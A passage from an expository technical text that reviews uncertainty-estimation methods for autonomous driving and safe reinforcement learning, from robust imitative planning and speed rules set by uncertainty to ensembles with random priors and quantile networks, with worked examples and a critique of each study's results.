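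A planner can use disagreement among the networks in an ensemble to choose a different path instead of sounding an alarm. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method, robust imitative planning, which trains the ensemble on recordings of expert driving. Each network scores a candidate path by the logarithm of how likely the expert would have been to drive it in the given scene.

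The worst-case rule takes each path's lowest score and chooses the path for which it is highest:

chosen path = arg max over paths [ min over networks (score of the path) ]

The planner also favours paths that end near the destination. The following invented example leaves that part out.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Best score | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
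| A | −1 | −12 | −14 | −1 | −9 | −14 |
| B | −2 | −2 | −8 | −2 | −4 | −8 |
| C | −4 | −5 | −6 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

A planner with only network 1 would choose path A, which is extremely unlikely for an expert according to the other two networks. Averaging the scores selects path B, although its score from network 3 is poor. The worst-case rule selects path C, which ranks first only under network 3 but has no very low score.

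These scores measure how closely a path resembles expert driving, while the expected-cost rule discussed for the Tempe crash accounts for the harm an action could do. If the expert never faced a similar situation, all the paths may score badly, and even the best-scoring one may end in a collision.

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of 27 driving tasks in CARLA. The networks learned from CARLA's autopilot in a single town. The tests used a busy town and roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles, all absent from the training. A drive counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The researchers ran each method ten times on every task.

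| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

The method in the second row is a control. It also uses an ensemble, but it scores each path by whichever network rates that path highest, and it does no better overall than a single network. The improvement in the last two rows must therefore come from taking the networks' disagreement into account, not just from having more networks.

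It is less clear that the worst-case rule is better than averaging, because each does better in two of the four settings. Some of the gains are also uncertain: on unusual turns, the difference between the single network and the worst-case rule is about as large as their standard errors, which are 11 and 14 percentage points. In the busy town, a rival system with direct access to the simulator's data did about as well as averaging.

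The comparison systems built on the same kind of network used lidar, so CARNOVEL does not show what a camera alone could achieve. Its results do suggest that success on a familiar test can be very misleading. According to Filos and colleagues, the single-network method had almost 100% success on CARLA's own challenge after training in one town and driving in another, but it succeeded in only one in five drives on roundabouts.

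Even the worst-case rule failed on 58% of the roundabout drives. For such situations, Filos and colleagues added a version that calculates the variance of the networks' scores for the chosen path, which in the example above is 0.7 for path C and 8 for path B. If the variance exceeds a threshold, an expert drives, and the ensemble learns from the new demonstration while the car is on the road.

Filos and colleagues looked at 50 crash scenes for each method and found that the variance four seconds before the crash was a useful sign of trouble, while the single network's own score was not. The variant that asks for help succeeded more often on the hardest tasks as it received more demonstrations. But the expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which is always ready to take over, whereas a person may be looking at a phone, as the operator in Tempe was. Learning on the road also risks making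 the networks forget what they knew before, as Filos and colleagues acknowledge.

### Letting uncertainty set the speed

A car can also respond to uncertainty in steps, slowing a little when uncertainty is moderate and stopping when it is high. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a real autonomous racing car for student competitions. The car's main software uses a camera and lidar to locate the traffic cones that mark the edges of the track, and plans a path and speed. A separate network uses the camera image to classify the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right, which gives seven classes. This network does not steer, but its uncertainty can reduce the planned speed.

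The classifier is a random-set network, which can assign probability to a set of classes as well as to single ones. Suppose it assigns 30% to "hard left", 20% to "medium left" and 50% to the set {medium left, hard left}. The 50% means that the turn is one or the other, with no preference between them. To obtain ordinary probabilities, a common method splits each set's share equally among its members:

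p(hard left) = 0.3 + 0.5 / 2 = 0.55
p(medium left) = 0.2 + 0.5 / 2 = 0.45

Manchingal and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one and a Bayesian one on images from Silverstone and a university test site. They took training and test images from a set of 919 showing normal track. Another 268 images, used only for testing, showed fallen cones, randomly placed cones and confusing junctions.

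| Network | Accuracy, seven classes | Accuracy, straight / left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Bayesian | 56.5% | 82.6% |
| Random-set | 75.5% | 87.5% |

The normal test set had only 184 images, so the random-set network's lead over the ordinary one in the seven-class test is 14 images. The random-set network also had clearly higher entropy on the confusing images than on the normal ones. The ordinary network tended to have low entropy, and the Bayesian one gave many normal images a moderate entropy of about 1.3. The comparison does not include Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble.

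On the track, the car kept its planned speed while the entropy was below 2.2. At 2.2 it began to slow, first to 90% of the planned speed, then to 80% and 60%, and at 2.6 it cut the throttle completely. With seven classes, entropy cannot exceed 2.81 bits. If the thresholds are in bits, the car began to slow when the network's uncertainty was about equal to a choice among four or five equally likely classes, and it cut the throttle at about six.

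Those settings are permissive. They also rely on entropy, which doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter, and the published error analysis suggests this is a problem. When the network mistook a hard right turn for a medium right, its average entropy was 2.45, enough to slow the car to 60%. The average was only 2.31 when it mistook a hard right for an easy left, a far more dangerous error, and the car would have slowed only to 80%.

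Entropy can also discard the information a random-set network provides by assigning probability to sets of classes. If the network assigns all its probability to the set {medium left, hard left}, splitting it equally gives each class 50% and an entropy of 1 bit. Assigning 50% directly to each class gives the same result, so a speed rule based on this entropy would treat both cases the same.

On a normal course, the car followed its planned speed closely for about 35 seconds, then slowed for some of the more complex turns, at times almost to a standstill. On a course with random and fallen cones, the entropy often exceeded 2.6 between about 15 and 45 seconds into the run, and the commanded speed repeatedly fell almost to zero. The system therefore worked in real time on a real vehicle and responded more strongly to the more unusual track.

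It is still unknown whether this made the car safer. Manchingal and colleagues report the speed commands but not how often the car crashed or left the track, and only the random-set network controlled the car. The near-stops on the normal course may have been sensible caution or false alarms.

### Large driving models without feedback

Newer end-to-end networks output a path several seconds long, and many tests of them are open-loop, meaning the network's decisions do not affect what it sees next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classifies the first version of the popular NAVSIM benchmark as open-loop because the network plans once from recorded images and other road users do not react. In a closed-loop test, such as Michelmore and colleagues' drives or CARNOVEL, a mistake changes the next image and can lead to another mistake.

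*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses NAVSIM to test both a fallback and an alternative to it. Its planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the one with the highest score. To measure the planner's uncertainty, *Centaur* sorts 100 of the paths into five groups by direction, from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. It then converts the totals to probabilities and calculates their entropy.

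With a threshold at half the maximum entropy, this measure caught 62.8% of the plans that failed completely. These failures made up 15.6% of the cases and overall accuracy was 73.6%, which implies that the measure also flagged about 24% of the other plans and that roughly two out of three warnings were false. Two other entropy measures caught almost as many failures, but a measure of disagreement among the planner's separate scores for safety, progress and comfort caught only 41.3%.

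The fallback replaced each flagged plan with the nearest of 20 stored paths that scored well on average. NAVSIM combines safety and progress in one score:

score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The fallback raised the collision part of the score from 98.4 to 99.7, where 100 means the car caused no collisions. But progress fell from 86.5 to 8.2, and the total score from 90.3 to 64.2. The fall in progress is puzzlingly large, because the failure test implies that the fallback should replace only about 30% of the plans, and the rest should have kept average progress above 50. Some fall is plausible, but its exact size needs checking.

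Centaur instead adjusts the network's weights slightly during the drive to lower its entropy. This raised the score to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers, and kept progress at 85.9. On 229 difficult scenes, the score rose from 56.5 to 74.1, but it fell from 71.6 to 59.3 in the 11 scenes about giving way.

The adjustment makes the network more decisive without giving it more information about the scene. It can help when most of the candidate paths in a direction are poor and one has an unusually high score. It does not help when the network is confidently wrong, and Sima and colleagues show a case in which the choice did not change. Lowering the entropy may also remove a warning that could have prompted a human to take over.

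*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a monitor, separate from the planner, that learns to flag plans likely to end in a collision. *SUPER-AD* (2025) instead builds uncertainty into the planner. It reports substantial safety gains, but again on NAVSIM, where other traffic doesn't react to the car.

### Closed-loop results

Closed-loop gains vary widely. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) generate 128 candidate paths from each set of camera and lidar data. A simple safety rule based on these paths raised the driving score in CARLA by 1.7%. A single planning model produces all the paths, so their spread may reflect the different reasonable ways to drive through a scene more than gaps in what the model has learned.

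A much larger gain comes from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, who use a vision-language model to describe the scene in words. A car slowing down ahead, for example, may be giving way, preparing to turn or reacting to something out of view. DriveMind keeps several such explanations and gives each a weight. About twice a second, the model updates the explanations and scores how well each one fits the latest image:

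new weight ∝ old weight × exp(score / β)

The constant β controls how quickly the weights change, and the system rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose two explanations start with equal weights, β is 0.5, and their scores are 0.8 and 0.3. After one update the weights are 73% and 27%, and after a second update with the same scores they are 88% and 12%. A faster network plans the path about ten times a second, using a weighted combination of all the explanations.

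Shi and colleagues tested DriveMind on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. The comparison system used the same models but only one explanation, newly generated from the current observation.

| | One explanation | Several explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 68.5 | 81.4 |
| Routes completed successfully | 41.4% | 54.1% |
| Success in giving way | 30.0% | 70.0% |
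| Success in overtaking | 57.8% | 91.1% |
| Efficiency score | 134.8 | 114.8 |

The driving score rose most in encounters with oncoming traffic and at junctions without signals, by about 20 points each. Both situations involve uncertainty about other drivers' intentions, which SIGMA, the system that queried a remote model about unknown objects, did not cover. Part of the improvement may come from memory, since the comparison system did not carry its explanation from one update to the next. The lower efficiency score suggests that the car was safer partly because it drove more slowly. It still failed on almost half the routes.

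DriveMind's weights have the same weakness as softmax, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 0.6 and 0.1 would give the same 73% and 27% as 0.8 and 0.3, although both explanations fit the image less well. One explanation can get nearly all the weight even if none of them is right. Shi and colleagues describe the weights as relative support, not calibrated probabilities. The system generates new explanations when the existing ones become too similar, but nothing ensures that the correct one is among them.

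*UnsDrive* (2026) represents the unknown more directly, by having its planner reason about regions of space whose contents are unknown. It is designed for mines, where dust and poor visibility can hide much of the scene and there are few lane markings or kerbs to follow. It drove more safely and robustly than the systems it was compared with, including in closed-loop tests, but all the tests were run in a simulator.

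## Reinforcement learning for robots that must not collide

The steering networks described so far learned mostly from recorded driving, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent usually has to collide with things before it can learn to avoid them. On a real drone or car, a single fast collision may destroy the machine or injure someone. The agent can reject dangerous actions by using a network that predicts collisions, but that network learns from the agent's own experience, so its predictions are least reliable in places the agent has never been, where it may rate a path into a wall as safe.

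### Early collisions at low speed

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, proposed that a robot should have its early collisions at low speed, where they do little damage, and go faster as its predictions improve. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and outputs a score *f* for a collision during that sequence, which lasts between 1.2 and 2 seconds. The logistic function, the equivalent of softmax for a yes-or-no question, converts the score into a probability:

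p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

After each round of practice, the robot adds the new images, movements and outcomes to its data and retrains the network.

Kahn and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty by combining an ensemble of networks with dropout. Each network learns from a different random sample of the robot's experience, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all. The simulations used 50 networks, but the real robots used only five because they had to choose their movements in real time.

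The planner adds a multiple λ of the spread of the scores to their average:

cautious p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(average f + λ × spread of f)))

It adds the spread before converting to a probability because the logistic function can hide disagreement. Scores of −5 and −10 are far apart, for example, but both become probabilities below 1%. The total cost of a plan is then

cost = cost of missing the target speed + cautious p × w × speed²

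where *w* sets how much a collision matters. Halving the speed cuts the collision part of the cost to a quarter. When uncertainty is high, the cheapest plan is therefore often a slow one, without any separate rule for slowing down.

A simplified example adds the spread directly to the probability, with λ = 1:

| Path | Average collision probability | Spread | Average + one spread |
|---|---|---|---|
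| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The robot would otherwise take path B, which has the lower average, but the penalty makes it take path A because the networks agree about A and disagree widely about B.

The robot can still try path B by slowing down. At half speed, B's 0.23 counts for a quarter as much, or about 0.06, which is less than A's 0.12 at full speed. If the delay matters little, the robot takes B slowly and learns what is there. If the average then stays at 0.08 and the spread shrinks to 0.02, B's total falls to 0.10, and the robot can take it at full speed.

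### Results with a quadrotor and a model car

Kahn and colleagues first simulated a quadrotor drone that had to fly past a pillar at 0.5 m/s using camera images of only 16 × 16 pixels. Without the uncertainty penalty, the drone came close to the target speed by the end of training but had fast collisions along the way. The penalty made collisions slower, but with large values of λ the drone also learned more slowly and never reached the best performance.

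To test whether the penalty worked simply by slowing the drone everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and worsened the flying, while a constant of 100 made training much safer but left the drone far from its target speed. When the planner ignored uncertainty, raising *w*, the cost of a collision, did not make training safer either. These results are good evidence that the spread was higher where caution was useful.

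The real quadrotor, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s. Training started with six demonstrations by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training the pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision. In five training runs with the penalty (λ = 2), the drone had substantially fewer collisions than without it, especially at higher speeds. But it took longer to approach the target speed, and its final performance was worse.

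A one-tenth-scale model car learned from scratch to drive at 1.2 m/s among obstacles. Each training run included about 15 minutes of driving, and the car was allowed to crash at full speed. With λ = 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s. At the end of training, both versions avoided a collision in almost 70% of their drives. Each version had only two training runs, so the 13% difference could easily be due to chance.

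### Pedestrians who do not give way

A pillar stays where it is, but a pedestrian may step aside or keep walking. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, adapted the method to moving obstacles in a simulator. Their agent receives the pedestrian's position, velocity and size instead of a camera image. It uses recurrent networks, which process a series of observations in order and so can pick up patterns in how someone moves. Five networks with 20 dropout passes each give 100 predictions, which took 32 milliseconds per step on average. The agent compares 11 possible headings and takes the one with the lowest cost:

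cost = 25 × average p + 200 × variance of p + 2 × time to goal

Unlike Kahn and colleagues, they do not multiply the uncertainty term by speed. They point out that slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for instance on a highway, so their agent steers away from uncertain regions instead.

The agent trained with a simulated pedestrian that cooperated in avoiding collisions. Lütjens and colleagues then corrupted the agent's observations in four ways not used in training. The table gives the variance of the collision predictions, summed over all 11 headings and averaged over the test.

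| Observations | Summed variance |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Random noise added | 0.82 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 |
| One in five missing | 1.93 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 |

The agent collided less often than a version without the variance term when the observations were noisy or lacked position or velocity. The two versions collided about equally often when one in five observations was missing, though the version without the term took longer to reach its goal. They performed about equally well in the training conditions. The comparison version was also trained without the variance term, so part of the difference may come from what the two versions encountered during training.

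All four tests simulate faulty sensors. Lütjens and colleagues also replaced the cooperative pedestrian with an uncooperative one, the kind that originally motivated the work, but the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that dropout may be overconfident, or that the new behaviour resembled the training data, since even cooperative pedestrians walk straight ahead while they are far away. If the second explanation is right, a better uncertainty estimate would not help until the pedestrian fails to step aside, and by then the robot may be close to them.

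Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp (2019), in *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem when they rebuilt the dropout ensemble. They tested it with an obstacle that behaved differently from those in training, starting from a random position and going straight to its goal. The ensemble's average variance was 0.001 in training conditions and did not change with the new behaviour, even after they added noise. It rose to 0.007 only when five of the last eight observations were also missing.

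The alternative to the ensemble was a Bayesian recurrent network with a bell curve for every weight. Its average variance rose from 0.002 in training conditions to 0.003 with the new behaviour, 0.006 with added noise and 0.039 with missing observations. It had fewer collisions than the ensemble and passed the obstacle at a greater distance. But with cost weights of 200 for variance and 25 for collision probability, a rise of 0.001 in variance adds only as much cost as a rise of 0.8 percentage points in collision probability. The Bayesian network also made no wrong predictions in familiar conditions, while the ensemble made some, so its advantage may come as much from better predictions as from better uncertainty estimates.

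Another approach measures how far recent predictions of people's movements have missed. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) uses an adaptive form of conformal prediction to draw a region of uncertainty around each pedestrian's predicted path, and enlarges the region when recent predictions have been poor. The robot can then become more cautious after a wrong prediction, even one that all the networks in an ensemble would have agreed on, but only once the error has happened.

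In simulated crowds where a fifth of the people rushed at up to 2 m/s, the success rates of the two versions of this method were about 9 and 10 percentage points lower than in normal crowds. Other methods' success rates fell by 13 to 19 points. The drop was 18.5 points for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent and 17.1 for one with the adaptive uncertainty estimates, so the estimates did little by themselves. In another test, the simulated people followed different movement rules, and every method did better than in the familiar crowds. So unfamiliar behaviour is not always more dangerous, and in such cases extra caution would only have slowed the robot.

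### Known dangers in new places

Uncertainty about a new environment can also make an agent fail to avoid a danger it has already met. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a limited number of simulated environments and tested them in new ones with the same dangers. They considered it acceptable for an agent to fail to reach the goal in time, but catastrophic for it to fall into lava.

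Their first environments were grids of 5 × 5 cells with one goal and one cell of lava. An ordinary agent that had learned to estimate Q-values still walked into lava on new grids, even after training on 1,000 of them. Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies:

- An ensemble of nine agents, which takes the action with the highest average Q-value. If one member overrates a step into the lava, the other eight can outweigh it.
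- A blocker, which is a separate network trained on past actions to recognise those that end in catastrophe. It rejects an action if the estimated danger is above a threshold, then checks the next-best action. If it rejects every action, the episode ends.

The ensemble and the blocker both reduced catastrophes significantly. However, after training on more than 100 grids, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the ordinary agent, possibly because the blocker raised too many false alarms. The ensemble's benefit came from averaging its members, since it never penalized disagreement among them.

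The results were worse in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and combined their choices by averaging or by majority vote. Neither method significantly reduced falls into lava on new levels, and dropout did worse than a single ordinary agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect the reason is the delay between a mistake and the agent's death. On the grid, the agent dies one step after choosing the wrong action, whereas in CoinRun it lands in the lava several steps after jumping and cannot change course in the air.

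The ensemble's disagreement still had some value as a warning. Each agent estimates its future reward, and Kenton and colleagues combined the average μ and the spread σ of those estimates into an alarm signal:

U = α × μ + β × σ

With ten training levels, including the spread improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead or with 25 training levels. The proposal is to use the signal to call for human help, but in this game a warning one step before the lava comes too late because the agent is already falling. A useful warning would have to come before the jump, and the spread helped least with these earlier predictions.

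### Exploring and staying safe with the same estimate

An agent should try actions whose results it cannot yet predict if it needs to learn quickly, but avoid them if it must stay safe. The same uncertainty estimate can serve both goals, with opposite signs. In the example of the two paths, subtracting one spread instead of adding it gives path A a score of 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 and path B a score of 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07. The robot chooses the path with the lower score, which is now B. The scores are no longer probabilities, but they still rank the paths.

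Lütjens and colleagues steadily raise the weight on the variance during training, from −50,000, which strongly attracts the agent to uncertain actions, to 200, which makes it avoid them. They tested this with an obstacle directly between the agent and its goal. With a constant weight, the agent never learned to go around the obstacle and 80% of its runs ended in collisions, whereas with the rising weight it found a better route.

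A bonus for uncertainty works in a simulator, where early collisions do no damage. On a real robot, a large bonus would encourage the collisions that the designers want to prevent. Kahn and colleagues' speed-dependent cost is safer because it lets the robot explore slowly, but it does not encourage exploration.

Without such encouragement, a cautious robot can get stuck. If it always takes path A, it collects no data about path B, so B's spread stays high and the robot keeps avoiding it, even if B is safer. Kahn and colleagues suggest this as one reason their real quadrotor's final performance was disappointing. They also suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been too high, which would leave a robot "perpetually scared".

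*Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) compares robot navigation with and without an incentive to explore. The full system scores actions by how much they should reduce its uncertainty as well as by how much closer they bring it to the goal. It moved around, gathered varied views and worked out where it was. A version that scored only progress towards the goal largely stayed in place, and did not gather varied views or work out its location.

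Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to balance a bonus against a penalty. Their agent learns several models of how the robot responds to commands, all of them plausible given the data. For each practice run it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward that meets two conditions:

expected harm ≤ limit − margin, in every sampled model

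expected uncertainty along the path ≥ threshold

If the most rewarding policy already leads through enough unfamiliar situations, the second condition has no effect. Otherwise the agent looks for a more informative policy only among those that meet the safety condition. If no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends.

Under the first condition, a single bad prediction is enough to rule out a policy, even if the average over the models would pass. This is similar to Filos and colleagues' worst-case rule for driving paths.

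For one version of the method, Vignola and colleagues prove that the robot stays within the harm limit throughout learning, with high probability. The proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the robot's true behaviour. If each sample has a probability *q* of being close, and δ is the accepted chance that none is, the number of samples M must satisfy

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − q)

If *q* is 1% and *δ* is 5%, 299 samples are enough. If *q* is one in a million and *δ* stays the same, about three million are enough. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover so few samples.

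The proof also assumes that the designers know how wrong their initial model could be, and that they start with at least one policy that is safe despite those errors. The limit applies to the *expected* harm in a run, so it can allow a rare, severe collision if most runs are harmless. A robot that must never make a particular mistake needs a stricter condition, which Vignola and colleagues leave to future work.

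The proof guarantees a nearly optimal result only among policies that the robot can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. If every path to a better policy passes through unsafe ones, the robot may never find it.

### Real robots in 2025 and 2026

Vignola and colleagues tested their method on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. For this test, they used an ensemble of neural networks, so the proof does not apply. The car first learned from recorded real drives, then continued to learn on the track. The measure of harm was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, which, like Kahn and colleagues' cost function, depends on the square of the speed. Over three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the harm limit. A version that checked only the ensemble's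 average prediction did more harm during training.

*ATOM-CBF* (2025) widens the safety margin in a robot's controller as the epistemic uncertainty of its perception network rises, so the robot keeps a greater distance from obstacles. The paper tests this on a small race car and a four-legged robot.

The clearest comparison with and without uncertainty comes from a robot arm. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a Franka arm to plug a USB connector into a computer's circuit board without pressing too hard or touching forbidden areas. Before every movement, a separate network estimates the risk of a violation:

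risk = violation now + (1 − violation now) × γ × expected risk at the next step

Here "violation now" is 1 or 0, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives less weight to later events. If γ is 0.9 and a violation is certain three steps from now, the risk is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The estimate can therefore rise before the fatal step, which the agents in CoinRun needed.

The network is evidential, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty in the same pass. When Shithil and Liu gave it more training examples from one region of the task, its uncertainty there fell steadily, as it should. If the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45, a recovery policy takes over, moves the arm to a safer position, and returns control. The recovery policy learned beforehand from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from near-failures, so the arm did not have to practise recoveries close to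 an accident.

Each method had three separate training sessions of three hours on the real arm. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate after training.

| Method | Unsafe events | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary risk network with recovery | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

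Adding uncertainty estimates halved unsafe events and raised the success rate, so caution did not hinder learning on this task. One likely reason is that the recovery policy let the arm try the task again, whereas Kahn and colleagues' penalty could only slow the robot or send it elsewhere. Unsafe events fell by only 14% in a simulated task of carrying a nut to a peg.

Uncertainty worked best when combined with the risk estimate. Across the real task and two simulated ones, using both gave 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. A rule based only on uncertainty allows actions that are familiar but dangerous.

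SEVI was also faster than an ensemble, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the real arm compared with 8.2. With unfamiliar objects and cable layouts around the circuit board, it missed 43% of the unsafe attempts, compared with 57% for the ensemble, and correctly passed 91% of the safe ones. Even in the training sessions, there were 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes. That rate may be acceptable for a robot arm that can jam a connector, but not for a vehicle among pedestrians.

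## Reinforcement learning for lane changes and junctions

A reinforcement-learning agent for driving can choose a manoeuvre, such as changing lane, braking or crossing a junction, and leave the details to conventional control software. With only a few manoeuvres to choose from, a supervising program can check the agent's choice before the vehicle carries it out. Kahn and colleagues penalised their robots' uncertain plans. On the road, a common alternative is to overrule any choice whose uncertainty exceeds a set limit.

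### Ensembles with random priors

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an agent to drive a 16-metre truck and trailer on a simulated three-lane highway. Once a second, the agent chose one of ten actions. It could brake hard at 4 m/s² or pick one of nine combinations of a lane choice (stay, left or right) and a mild speed change (up, none or down). It earned reward for driving fast and lost reward for colliding, getting too close to other vehicles and changing lane.

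Ten networks estimated the Q-value of each action, and each learned from its own random half of the agent's experience. Each also had a random prior function, which Osband and colleagues had introduced in 2018 to help agents explore. This is a second network with random weights that never change. The estimate combines the two:

Q-value = output of trained network + β × output of fixed network

Suppose the correct value of a familiar action is 10, β is 1, and the fixed networks of two ensemble members output 3 and −2. Training adjusts the members' trainable networks until they output 7 and 12, so both members estimate 10. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed networks might output −4 and 5, while the trained networks, with no examples to correct them, still output about 7 and 12. The estimates are then about 3 and 17, and this disagreement shows that the agent has not learned what to do there.

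Random priors make it less likely that all the networks agree by accident far from the training data. But the size of the disagreement depends partly on β, which the designer chooses. Hoel and his co-authors set β to 50 for highway driving, then to 1 and 300 in two later studies of junctions, so a threshold chosen for one agent is of little use for another.

To decide whether to trust an action, Hoel and colleagues calculate the relative spread of its estimates:

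relative spread = standard deviation of the ten Q-values / their average

An average of 50 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a relative spread of 0.01. The agent rejects every action whose relative spread is above a threshold and takes the best of the rest. If none remains, it falls back on staying in its lane and braking hard.

The relative spread grows as the average approaches zero, even if the networks disagree no more than before. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives a relative spread of 0.05 around an average of 10, but 0.5 around an average of 1. Adding a fixed bonus to every reward would also change which actions pass, without the agent having learned anything.

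### A stopped car and a speeding car

After four million training steps, the relative spread of the chosen actions in ordinary traffic had settled at around 0.01, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. Choosing the threshold this way requires no examples of unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show how many dangers the threshold will detect.

They then tested situations absent from the training. With an oncoming vehicle on the one-way highway, the spread was always above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In another test, the truck was travelling at 25 m/s towards a stopped car 300 m ahead, and slower traffic blocked the next lane. An agent with a single network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble also gave its highest value to keeping the same speed, but its spread exceeded the threshold as soon as the stopped car came within the 200 m sensor range. The truck braked hard and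 stopped in time.

In a third test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the neighbouring lane while a slow vehicle blocked the truck. The ordinary agent changed lane and caused a collision. The ensemble also favoured changing lane, but the relative spread was above 0.025 for that action and about 0.015 for staying in lane and slowing gently, so the truck waited until the car had passed.

The last result depended on a narrow margin, since a threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change and one of 0.01 would have rejected many choices in ordinary traffic. These tests are also single examples, so they do not provide collision rates. Hoel and colleagues left the check off in ordinary highway traffic, where the ensemble learned to avoid all collisions without it, so the study does not show how many false alarms the check would have caused.

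### Junctions with faster traffic

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) applied the same method to a car crossing a junction with up to four other vehicles. The agent could go, give way, or follow another vehicle. Three-quarters of the other vehicles drove through the junction regardless of what the agent's car did.

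Here the relative spread averaged about 0.04 in ordinary traffic, with 99% of values below about 0.15, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.2. The trained ensemble still had occasional collisions in its 100 test drives, and the check prevented all of them. In one of these collisions, the spread rose well before the crash, while the agent was making the wrong choices. Such situations were probably rare in training, so the networks had learned little about them. A hundred drives without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

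The researchers then raised the other vehicles' speed from a normal range of 8 to 12 m/s to as much as 20 m/s. Without the check, the agent misjudged fast vehicles and pulled out in front of them. The check prevented most of the resulting collisions, and more drives triggered the fallback as traffic got faster. The study plots the collision and fallback rates as curves but doesn't state the figures.

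In ordinary traffic, 99% of the values were below 0.15, so the check should reject fewer than 1% of the agent's choices. But the agent made four decisions per second, or 14,400 per hour, and 1% of those is 144. The true number could be much lower, and rejections probably come in clusters, but even a few dozen sudden stops an hour would be too many.

The fallback in this study was to give way, braking at up to 10 m/s² with no limit on how abruptly the braking began. That deceleration is slightly more than the acceleration of gravity and well above the 7 m/s² limit of Uber's test car in Tempe. A real car could not brake that hard on a wet road, so the simulation may overstate how many collisions a late warning can prevent.

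### Quantiles of the return

Some dangers do not cause an agent's networks to disagree. At a junction with a blocked view, for example, a hidden car may appear one time in ten. After training on many such crossings, the networks all agree on the value of crossing, although it is risky. The risk comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which a network cannot represent if it estimates only the average return.

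The return is the total reward that follows an action, with later rewards counting for less. If the same action were repeated 100 times from the same state and the returns were sorted from worst to best, the 10% quantile would be the value that the worst ten fall below, and the 50% quantile would be the middle value. A quantile network receives a percentage as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile. To learn the 10% quantile, training penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate, which pushes the output down until only one return in ten is below it.

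*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) first tested a single quantile network on a 12-metre truck approaching a junction with a blocked view and little crossing traffic. An agent trained to maximise its average return crossed at full speed and collided in 10.8% of drives. Another agent, trained to maximise the average of the worse half of its returns, slowed down until it could see and collided in 0.1% of drives. Its average crossing time was 24.0 seconds, compared with 15.8 seconds for the first agent.

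The quantiles show that the faster agent had learned the risk of a collision but crossed anyway. The reward was 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision, and each second of delay reduced the reward's value by 5%. Crossing fast was therefore worth roughly 0.892 × 10 − 0.108 × 10, or 7.8, while crossing safely 8.2 seconds later was worth about 10 × 0.95^8.2, or 6.6. A larger collision penalty could have changed this choice, but a better uncertainty estimate would not have.

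### Separating risk from ignorance

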